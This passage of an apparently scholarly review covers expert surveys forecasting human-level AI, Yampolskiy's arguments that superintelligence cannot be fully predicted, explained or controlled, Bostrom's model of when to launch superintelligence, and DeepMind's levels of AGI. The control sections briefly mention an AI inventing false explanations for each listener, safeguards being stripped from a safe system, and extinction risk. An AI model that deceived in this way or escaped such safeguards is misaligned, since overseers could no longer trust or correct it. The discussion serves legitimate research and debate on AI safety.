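The next survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had a larger and more uniform sample. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Grace and colleagues kept the term HLMI but used a much stricter definition, under which machines must be able to do every task without help, and do it "better and more cheaply than human workers".

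This definition of HLMI is close to superintelligence. It rules out the many weaknesses that Müller and Bostrom's definition allows, and it requires the machine to cost less than a person. It doesn't specify which "human workers" the machine must outperform. If they include the best in each field, HLMI would slightly surpass the all-round expert that Genewein and colleagues already consider arguably superintelligent, and would lack only the large margin that "greatly exceeds" requires.

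Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions, as they report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The 2023 version went to researchers who had published in six leading venues instead of two, and 2,778 people replied. Both versions told respondents to ignore jobs in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them for it.

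*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that used a looser definition, under which machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The next table compares the years in which each survey's combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey | People in the sample | What machines must do | 50% chance | Years ahead |
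|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | about 27 |
| 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid human | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 | As in 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2016 | 2047 | 24 |

Respondents should give a later date for a harder test, and the change from 2040 to 2061 fits that. But respondents in 2019 gave almost the same date for an easier test as those in the surveys before and after gave for stricter ones. Respondents may have pictured human-level AI in general and paid little attention to whether a definition required 90% of tasks or all of them. The comparison is imperfect because three years passed between surveys. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also warns that much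 of the 2019 data is not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions and small wording changes can greatly affect the answers.

Zhang and colleagues also asked some of the 2016 respondents the original question again three years later. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

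In 2023, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The additional venues don't explain why the 50% date was so much earlier than in 2022. Grace and colleagues compared authors from the two original conferences with the rest, and the two groups' dates for HLMI differed by about three months.

### How thousands of answers become one year

The year 2047 is when the average of all the respondents' probabilities reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's answer. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. To get a probability for every year, the researchers fitted a gamma curve, which has two adjustable numbers and climbs from zero towards 100%, to each person's three points. The researchers then averaged everyone's probabilities year by year.

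Suppose there are only two respondents. Ann thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years, and Bob thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving within 100 years. Their other answers exactly fit the simplest kind of gamma curve, on which the chance that HLMI has not yet arrived halves every 10 years for Ann and every 100 years for Bob.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
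| Ann | 1.5 years | 10 years | 33 years |
| Bob | 15 years | 100 years | 332 years |
| Halfway between their answers | 8 years | 55 years | 183 years |
| Average of their curves | 3 years | 26 years | 232 years |

With two people, the median is halfway between their answers, at 55 years. The averaged curve reaches 50% after only 26 years, when Ann's probability is 83.5% and Bob's is 16.5%. It also reaches 10% sooner than the halfway point between their 10% years, and 90% later than the halfway point between their 90% years. Ann's early forecast supplies most of the probability in the first few years, while Bob's late one keeps the average below 90% for centuries.

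A combined 10% chance by 2027 could therefore come from a fifth of researchers giving 50% and everyone else giving 0%, so a typical researcher may not have given 10%. In the 2016 survey's question about when machines could do every job, the averaged curve reached 10% after 20 years and 50% after 122. The median answers for those probabilities were 50 and 100 years, though they presumably came only from the people who were asked for a number of years.

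Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of each of the two numbers that define the gamma curves, which makes the result less sensitive to extreme answers. For the 2016 data, this moves the 50% date only from 2061 to 2058, but it makes the curve steeper, bringing its early and late dates closer to the middle. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, rates the effect of median aggregation on the curve as "high" but his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". There is no obviously correct way to summarise a group that disagrees this much, though averaging the curves at least keeps the disagreement visible.

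Gamma curves also can't represent somebody who thinks HLMI may never come, because they all approach 100%. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with 100 million years. This at least keeps the sceptics in the average, whereas Müller and Bostrom left them out.

### Tasks and occupations

The surveys also asked some respondents, chosen at random, about the "full automation of labor" (FAOL), when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents put FAOL much later than HLMI. Yet machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do the tasks that make up any occupation, so FAOL should come at about the same time as HLMI or earlier.

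| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences in the questions. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has thought about "every task" in the abstract. In 2023, the late occupations that respondents named were most often in computing and mathematics.

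Forecasts for single occupations show the same inconsistency. In 2016, North American respondents expected machines to do every task better than people in 74 years, but to replace AI researchers in 124. Asian respondents gave 30 years for every task and 109 for AI researchers. AI research consists of tasks, so in each region the two forecasts can't both be right. In 2023 the combined forecasts again placed the replacement of surgeons and AI researchers after HLMI. They also placed solving a famous open problem in mathematics after HLMI, although HLMI covers every task.

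The surveys assigned the questions to different people at random, so the groups should have held much the same views. The most likely explanation for the difference is that many respondents don't take "every task" literally. If so, the HLMI dates are forecasts of a very capable machine that still can't do some tasks, and the FAOL dates may be closer to what the definition requires. Imagining particular jobs may also make people too pessimistic about machines. A rough check favours the HLMI dates. The 2023 respondents estimated how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered during their careers, and extrapolating from their estimates gives a median of 19 years to cover the rest. That is much closer to the HLMI figure of 24 years than to the FAOL figure of 93, although an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

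Publicity for the surveys has focused on the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace (2022) announced the 2022 results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and conceded that the headline figure was "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation.

### Years and probabilities

Another simple change in wording doubles the forecast. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 or 40 years. Both groups were estimating points on the same curve, so their answers should agree. In 2023, the first group put the 50% chance 17 years away, in 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, in 2057.

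The same thing happened in every earlier survey that used both versions. In 2019, the people who supplied years gave dates that were 57% nearer. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which version produces better forecasts, so they averaged the two, and the later surveys did the same. The date of 2047 therefore depends partly on giving each version to half of the sample. The same people answering in the same month would have produced a date of 2040 if they had all been asked for years, or 2116 if they had been asked only about occupations.

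Because of this problem, the surveys are much better for detecting changes in opinion than for establishing a date. The 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same wording and the same mixture of versions, so the move from 2060 to 2047 is a real change in what researchers said. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was slightly shorter than the combined 2022 forecast.

### From HLMI to superintelligence

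Most of these surveys ask when human-level AI will arrive and ask about superintelligence only in a follow-up question. In 2023, the follow-up asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 2 years and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 60%, compared with 10% and 50% in 2016.

The probability given to superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI fell from 75% in Müller and Bostrom's survey to between 50% and 60% in the later ones, even though HLMI in the later surveys is already better than people at everything, which should shorten the wait. The difference probably has more to do with the respondents than with the definitions, as the most cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey had also said 50%.

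AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defined "vastly better" in this question as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine that was barely better than people but cost a thousandth as much would count, though it wouldn't be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Only 282 of the 2,778 respondents answered the question.

No survey in the series gives a year for superintelligence, but the 2023 answers give a rough minimum for the chance that it arrives by 2077. If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and vastly better machines have a 60% chance of following within 30 years, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The total should be somewhat higher, because HLMI might arrive after 2047 and still lead to vastly better machines by 2077. This figure is only a guide to what respondents would have said if asked directly, because it combines an averaged curve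 with a median answer and assumes that the wait between the two events doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives.

Other respondents considered the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does nearly all research makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument was broadly correct. But respondents asked for the chance of a dramatic speed-up after HLMI gave a median of only 20% within two years and 80% within thirty years. These answers fit Bostrom's moderate or slow takeoff better than a fast one, though few respondents ruled out any of the three.

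### Who answers

People who think the subject is misguided may not fill in a questionnaire about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They tried to measure the problem by pressing 28 people who hadn't replied, and three answered. Two of the three were highly cited authors, who gave earlier dates than their group's average. That is mildly reassuring, but three answers are too few to show much.

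Response rates in the later surveys were lower, at 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods argues that this is normal for a large survey, since those sent to more than 20,000 people typically get about 10%. In 2023 the organisers offered $50 for taking part and described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people couldn't easily decide whether to respond based on their opinions. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

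In 2016, respondents averaged 2,740 citations and 8.6 years in the field, while non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, though they are too large to be due to chance. The differences probably had little effect on the forecasts, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI.

Where respondents had studied made much more difference. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 44 years earlier than those who had been undergraduates in North America. In 2023, the Asian group expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. Members of that group were also somewhat less likely to reply, so a representative sample might have produced a slightly earlier date.

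These checks cover facts researchers can look up, such as citations and universities, but they can't show whether people with the same background and different opinions were equally willing to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the 2023 survey with effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. The objection applies mainly to the questions about extinction, but people who worry about AI might also expect HLMI sooner. AI Impacts replies that such people are too few to affect the results much, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

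The surveys mostly avoid relying on enthusiasts, which is a good answer to the charge of bias but weakens the claim to expertise. In 2016, a third of respondents said they had thought about the question little or very little.

### Whether AI researchers can forecast AI

Researchers who know how to build AI systems may not know how quickly those systems will improve. Grace and colleagues cite a long study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude extrapolation did. They give two reasons to hope that AI researchers will do better. Progress in many technologies has been fairly regular over long periods, even though single breakthroughs are unpredictable. The average of many forecasts is also often more accurate than the forecast of one randomly chosen person.

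Averaging cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that everyone shares, such as framing effects, where a change of wording moves the whole group in the same direction. Grace and colleagues accept that these effects are evidence against the accuracy of the dates, but still regard AI researchers as among the best people to ask, because they know the technology and have seen how it develops. AI Impacts adds that any policy on AI depends on some guess about the future, and that the alternative to using surveys may be the unacknowledged guess of whoever makes the decision.

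Müller and Bostrom had already warned that predictions about AI are often inaccurate. They cite a study by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of famous past predictions, and add that forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years from the time they are made. If forecasts always followed this pattern, the predicted date would move a year later every year, and we could learn nothing from the surveys about when machines will outperform people.

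The surveys fit this pattern only in part. Müller and Bostrom's median was about 27 years away and the 2023 forecast was 24 years away, but the forecasts in between ranged from 38 to 45 years. At a 2006 conference that included many prominent AI researchers, 41% of those who voted said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Researchers repeating "25 years" wouldn't have given these answers, so the pattern is a better criticism of individual pundits than of large surveys.

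A more serious worry is how little the researchers anticipated. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 48% chose cognitive science, compared with 40% for neural networks and 36% for large datasets, the two main ingredients of today's language models. The forecast for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in little more than a year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. It was reasonable for researchers to revise their forecasts after its release, but the change suggests that in 2022 they had made little allowance for progress that was only months away.

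## Yampolskiy's impossibility claims and Bostrom's later views, 2019 to 2026

Since their books of 2014 and 2015, Yampolskiy and Bostrom have both considered whether anyone should build machines that outperform people, a question the surveys did not ask. Their answers have diverged. Yampolskiy argues that people could never fully predict, explain or control a superintelligence. He published these claims as papers in 2019 and 2020, and they became chapters of his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). Bostrom now argues that, for people alive today, a long wait for superintelligence could result in more life lost than saved.

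### Predicting a smarter agent

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody could "precisely and consistently predict" the actions of a superintelligence, even if they knew its goal. His proof is short:

1. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
2. Suppose a person could accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be just as smart.
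4. This contradicts the first step, so nobody can predict its decisions.

The third step assumes that you make the prediction unaided. If you could predict every move of a much stronger chess player that way, you could play those moves yourself and would be just as strong, which is why the step is appealing. But someone with a copy of a chess program could run it in advance and read off its next move without getting any better at chess.

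The proof also rules out only predicting every action. Someone might predict nearly all of a machine's actions, and the proof doesn't establish whether the rest would matter. The later journal version, listed in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), has a more exact subtitle, "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent". Yampolskiy accepts that people could still make statistical predictions better than chance.

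We can also predict results without predicting actions. Deep Blue's developers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win. Anyone who plays a modern chess program can be almost certain of losing without foreseeing its moves. Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom making a similar point in a comment on Vinge's essay. Bostrom thought we could predict that a superintelligence would spread through space, and perhaps much more if we had influenced its values.

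However, predicting that a machine will reach its goal isn't enough to ensure safety. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and most of them are unsafe. This problem doesn't arise in chess, because winning a game has no side effects. But we could correctly predict that a paperclip machine will make paperclips without knowing whether it will do so safely.

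Safety mainly depends on knowing what a machine won't do, and people can sometimes know this without predicting what it will do. A chess program can't make an illegal move if the software around it rejects illegal moves, and no legal move can injure its opponent, so the program is safe even though it is unpredictable. Yampolskiy's conclusion that AI can never be 100% safe therefore needs the further premise that certainty about safety requires predicting every action. His argument is stronger for machines that act in the world, because nobody has written rules for them that work as well as the rules of chess, but his proof doesn't show that such rules are impossible.

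His own case for danger relies on prediction too. In the same paper, he says that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals.

### Explaining its decisions

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) makes two closely related claims. The first, "unexplainability", is that an AI can't explain some of its decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second, "incomprehensibility", is that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

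Yampolskiy gives the example of a bank's neural network that uses a hundred facts about each applicant to decide whether to approve a loan. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and every weight in the network is accurate but useless. People can understand an explanation that lists only the two most important facts, but it omits the other 98, which also contributed and might have changed the result. A superintelligence's decisions would presumably involve billions of such factors.

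Yampolskiy argues that the problem is permanent by comparing explanation to compressing a file without losing information. No method can shorten every file. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, even counting the empty one, so at least two of the eight would have to share a shorter version. He infers that some decisions have no complete explanation simpler than the whole model. An AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but it would then sometimes have to reject the best one.

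An explanation doesn't have to preserve the whole model, which weakens the comparison with compression. Suppose missed payments put an applicant 30 points below the pass mark, and the other 99 facts together could have added at most 20. "You missed too many payments" is then a complete explanation of the refusal, although it leaves out the other facts. Other refusals will depend on dozens of small factors, and Yampolskiy is right about those. The compression argument doesn't establish how common such decisions are, or whether they include the ones that matter for safety.

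To illustrate incomprehensibility, Yampolskiy imagines a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. A good player can follow that justification, but others might have millions of steps or need concepts that no human can grasp. He compares humans to small children who ask where babies come from and get a simplified answer or a story about a stork.

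People can sometimes rely on a justification without understanding it. If a simple program checks a long mathematical proof, they need to understand only the theorem and the checker. This works when somebody can state exactly what the proof should establish, which is possible for checkmate but much harder for "this plan will not harm anyone". Without such a check, people would depend on the AI's own account. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could invent false explanations to suit each listener, which seems a more serious problem than the lack of complete explanations.

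### Four kinds of control

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) defines the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway |
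| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could use the exercise |

Yampolskiy argues from this that people can't have both control of an AI and complete safety. If they have the final say, they may give foolish, contradictory or malicious orders, which makes the system unsafe. If the AI has the final say, people have lost control, even if it looks after them well. He says merging people with machines wouldn't help, because the human brain would become the slow part of the combination and eventually have no role.

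The dilemma works only because Yampolskiy requires 100% safety. By that standard, people don't safely control cars or kitchen knives either. The implicit and aligned cars are reasonable compromises, in which the passenger still decides and the car uses some judgement about how to comply, as a taxi driver does when waiting for a lay-by before stopping.

He answers that where human existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This has some force when the risk is repeated. If a system had a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century. But at an annual risk of 0.01%, the chance would be 99%. Partial safety therefore matters, though the risk would have to be far lower than most industries accept.

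He also quotes a proof that nobody can control every AI in the world. Someone could take a safe system, remove its safeguards and distribute the result so widely that nobody could recall it. This shows that inventing one safe design isn't enough, but it assumes that nobody stops that person, which depends on security and law as well as mathematics.

### Programs that people build to be checked

Yampolskiy relies on Rice's theorem here too, but the theorem rules out only a method of checking that works for every program. People can still check particular programs, and Yampolskiy says that engineers can verify a simple noughts-and-crosses program from its source code. The board has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two symbols, so there are at most 19,683 positions, and a computer could check the program's move in every one.

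Developers could therefore build a program together with a proof of its safety, and refuse to run any program without one. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, although developers would reject many harmless programs. The approach is hard in practice because today's models get their behaviour from training, so developers don't design them in a form that is easy to check. It is also unclear how to define "safe" precisely enough to prove anything about a system that deals with people.

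Yampolskiy studies the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to it would also cover easier cases. But even if nobody can control such a system, people may still be able to control less powerful ones, or a superintelligence whose makers don't let it rewrite itself. He replies that advancing technology will eventually force us to face the hardest case, but this is a prediction, not a proven result.

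### Who has to prove what

*There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's announcement of Yampolskiy's 2024 book, gives his practical conclusion that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. This puts the burden of proof on developers, which is reasonable when the possible harm is extinction. But the lack of such a proof does not show that control is impossible.

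*On Controllability of AI* quotes several people who made this point before the book came out. Yudkowsky wrote that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. He meant possible in principle, and he has since become one of the strongest advocates of a ban. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought early failures to solve the problem were little evidence that it couldn't be solved. Another researcher, Tobias Baumann, put the chance of successful alignment in a narrow sense at about 80%, after allowing for more pessimistic views. Yampolskiy fairly complains that such optimism rests on opinion instead of proof, but he finds no rigorous proofs among earlier writers on his own side either.

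The impossibility claims also don't imply any particular probability of catastrophe. Yampolskiy says that losing control wouldn't necessarily threaten our existence, since it means only that the superintelligence decides everything. To conclude that humans would go extinct, he needs a separate argument about what it would decide, such as the one from instrumental goals.

### Life after the problem is solved

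Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that people have built superintelligence safely and shared the benefits, an outcome that Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee. It asks what people would then do with their lives. Machines would do all the paid work, and many other activities would also lose their practical purpose. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug kept them just as fit, or to study if a device could put the knowledge straight into their brain.

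Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could have pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as players do in games, and keep traditions and promises that a machine couldn't keep for them. Whether this would be enough for a meaningful life is partly a matter of taste. The book is about what we could gain, which Bostrom's 2014 book discussed much less than what we could lose.

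### The cost of waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the potential gain from building it against the risk. Yampolskiy and the writer Tam Hunt argued in 2023 that building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. The paper takes a "person-affecting" view, considering only the interests of people who already exist.

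His simplest model has two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

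which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The benefits don't have to be perfect for this to hold. If life afterwards were only half as good as life now, the limit would still be 94%. But the result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A more realistic model allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. The expected number of years left to each person, if the launch happens after t years, is

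E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

- m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today.
- r is how quickly safety research reduces that risk.

The first part of the formula counts the years people live while waiting. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

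The next table applies the model to a risk that falls by 10% a year. It shows the share of people alive today who would reach the long life, either by surviving the wait or because there was no wait.

| Delay | Still alive at launch | Reach the long life if the risk starts at 20% | Reach it if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 1 year | 97.5% | 80% | 54% |
| 5 years | 88% | 78% | 62% |
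| 10 years | 78% | 72% | 64% |
| 20 years | 61% | 59% | 57% |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay at about eight months if the risk from superintelligence starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. At 50%, ten years of safety research saves more people than ageing and disease kill in that time. At 20%, the first year of waiting makes almost no difference, and after that the delay loses more lives than it saves. The best delay is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

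People's interests also differ according to how long they have left to live. With a starting risk of 50%, the same formula gives an immediate launch as best for somebody with five years left and a delay of 14 years as best for somebody with seventy.

In the later models, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. The best plan is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, AGI is ten years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety research reduces it by 5% a year until AGI arrives. If developers could go as fast as they liked, their best choice in the model would be to launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

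Bostrom doesn't present this as a policy, since nobody can simply choose the date. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered more. It might also become permanent, move the work to secret military projects, or let computing power build up so that progress was more sudden afterwards. He is least worried about a leading company using its head start to take extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

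### What the model leaves out

Bostrom's model makes a short delay seem more harmful than it would be. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population, but his model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%. It applies that rate at every age, although most people with decades left to live are unlikely to die soon. With a realistic death rate, the best delay in the 20% example would be closer to ten years than to eight months.

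The 97% limit also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom tests a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes 1,400 years worth only about 33 and 40 years worth about 18, and lowers the limit to 44%.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the model leaves out most of what living people want, including happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replies that people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier launch. This answers the point about children, but he leaves the one about the world ending to an analysis of extinction risk that he may never write.

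Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, objects to the person-affecting view itself. He says it implies that every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answers that he doesn't endorse the view "all-things-considered" and is studying one part of a complicated ethical question. That is a good defence of the exercise but a weaker one of the paper's conclusion, where Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that this holds only on one moral view.

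The forum user cousin_it points out that the model treats death as the worst outcome, although a badly aligned AI, or one that served only the powerful, might keep people in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the good ones were good, the limit in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 49%.

Another reader asks why the paper doesn't estimate the chance of curing ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such a cure would justify waiting longer. If AGI already exists and carries a 50% risk, the cure would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

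Kulveit also expected people to cite the paper in support of speeding up AI, despite its disclaimers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarises its message as "we should go for it", though with a warning about the final stage. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it similarly and calls that position "abhorrent".

### Whether anyone should build it

Yampolskiy and Bostrom still agree that people could build a superintelligence, that it might kill everyone, and that limiting what it can do is at best a temporary safeguard. But Yampolskiy opposes building one without proof that people can control it, and he thinks no such proof is possible, so in effect he opposes ever building one. Bostrom wants people to build one eventually and considers a permanent ban one of the dangers.

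Bostrom and Yampolskiy disagree partly about safety. Bostrom treats the risk as something research can lower until it is worth taking, while Yampolskiy thinks it can never fall far enough. But this doesn't fully explain their disagreement, because in Bostrom's simplest model, Yampolskiy's pessimism about research removes the reason to wait. If superintelligence had a 90% chance of killing everyone and no research could reduce it, launching at once would be the best choice in that model, because a tenth of 1,400 years is still more than 40.

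The deeper difference is whether to judge the risk by its effect on individuals or on humanity. The comparison with surgery suits an individual, because each of us will die without some medical breakthrough. Humanity can continue without one, since new people replace those who die, so for the species, launching superintelligence looks much more like Russian roulette. Yampolskiy judges the risk by what it could do to humanity.

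Bostrom has often done the same. In 2003 he argued that, if future generations count, a very long delay could be worthwhile to make extinction less likely. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people should accept more. Even that is far below 97%. Bostrom hasn't said how much weight he would ultimately give to people who don't yet exist.

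## How laboratories and lawmakers define superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

Several AI companies now say they are trying to build superintelligence, and members of the US Congress have introduced bills to regulate or ban it. Bostrom's 2014 definition isn't precise enough for a law or an engineering target, since it doesn't specify which humans a machine must surpass or by how much. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have written their own definitions since 2023, and these differ so much that a machine could meet one and fall far short of another.

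### Levels of AGI

The first widely used scale came from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, or the range of tasks it can do that well. The table gives the levels with some of the paper's examples from 2023.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
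|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | Better than half of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
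| 4: Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

From Level 2 upwards, the comparison is only with adults who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This avoids the problem with Müller and Bostrom's "typical human", which is a poor standard for skills that most people lack, such as surgery.

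A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so it can perform far above that level on a few. The chatbots of 2023 were competent at short essays and simple programming, but Morris and colleagues put them at Level 1 because they were weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

The scale helps explain why people disagree about whether AGI exists. They may agree about what the machines can do but set the threshold for AGI at different levels. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI, which corresponds to Level 1. Most older definitions fit Level 2. The definition in OpenAI's charter requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is closer to Level 4.

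Morris and colleagues rate what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A machine that could replace lawyers would get the same rating even if the law forbade it to practise. Their definition requires a general system to be able to learn new skills and request help when needed, but it doesn't require physical skills.

The Level 5 definition of superintelligence sets no minimum margin over humans. It uses percentiles, which can't go above 100, so a machine slightly better than the best person in every field gets the same rating as one that is thousands of times better. The all-round expert from the first section, which equals the best specialist in every subject, would need only a tiny improvement in each to reach Level 5. Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" is a much higher standard. Level 5 also compares machines with individuals, so a machine could qualify as superintelligent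 and still do worse than a good team.

The scale's biggest gap is that it has no test. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to include and what share a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, judged that the systems of about 2024 were still at Level 1. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such criteria, reports that they also objected that the scale treats generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees instead. The objection is fair because a system that did a third of all mental work superbly would fit neither column. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the scale but finds that existing tests still don't cover the full range of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people. Any claim that a system has reached a particular level is therefore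 partly a guess.

### Ten thousand experts and ten years

Google DeepMind's 2026 report on the step from AGI to superintelligence uses a much higher bar. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most mental tasks, and equate this with Level 2. But Level 2 uses the median *skilled* adult. In translating Finnish into Portuguese, for example, that means matching a typical professional translator, while the median person can't do the task.

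Their informal definition requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using only 2010 technology. It must do this for virtually any task, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Ten thousand people working for ten years do 100,000 years of work, about as much as a large corporation or a whole specialised research field might do. Ngo's threshold of eight billion people working for one year involves 80,000 times as much labour, though very few of them would be experts on any given problem.

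The experts start from 2010 technology so that they can't build a superintelligence and have it do the task. Genewein and colleagues assume that tens of thousands of people couldn't build one from that starting point within ten years. This assumption seems safe, because the actual AI field hadn't done so by 2020.

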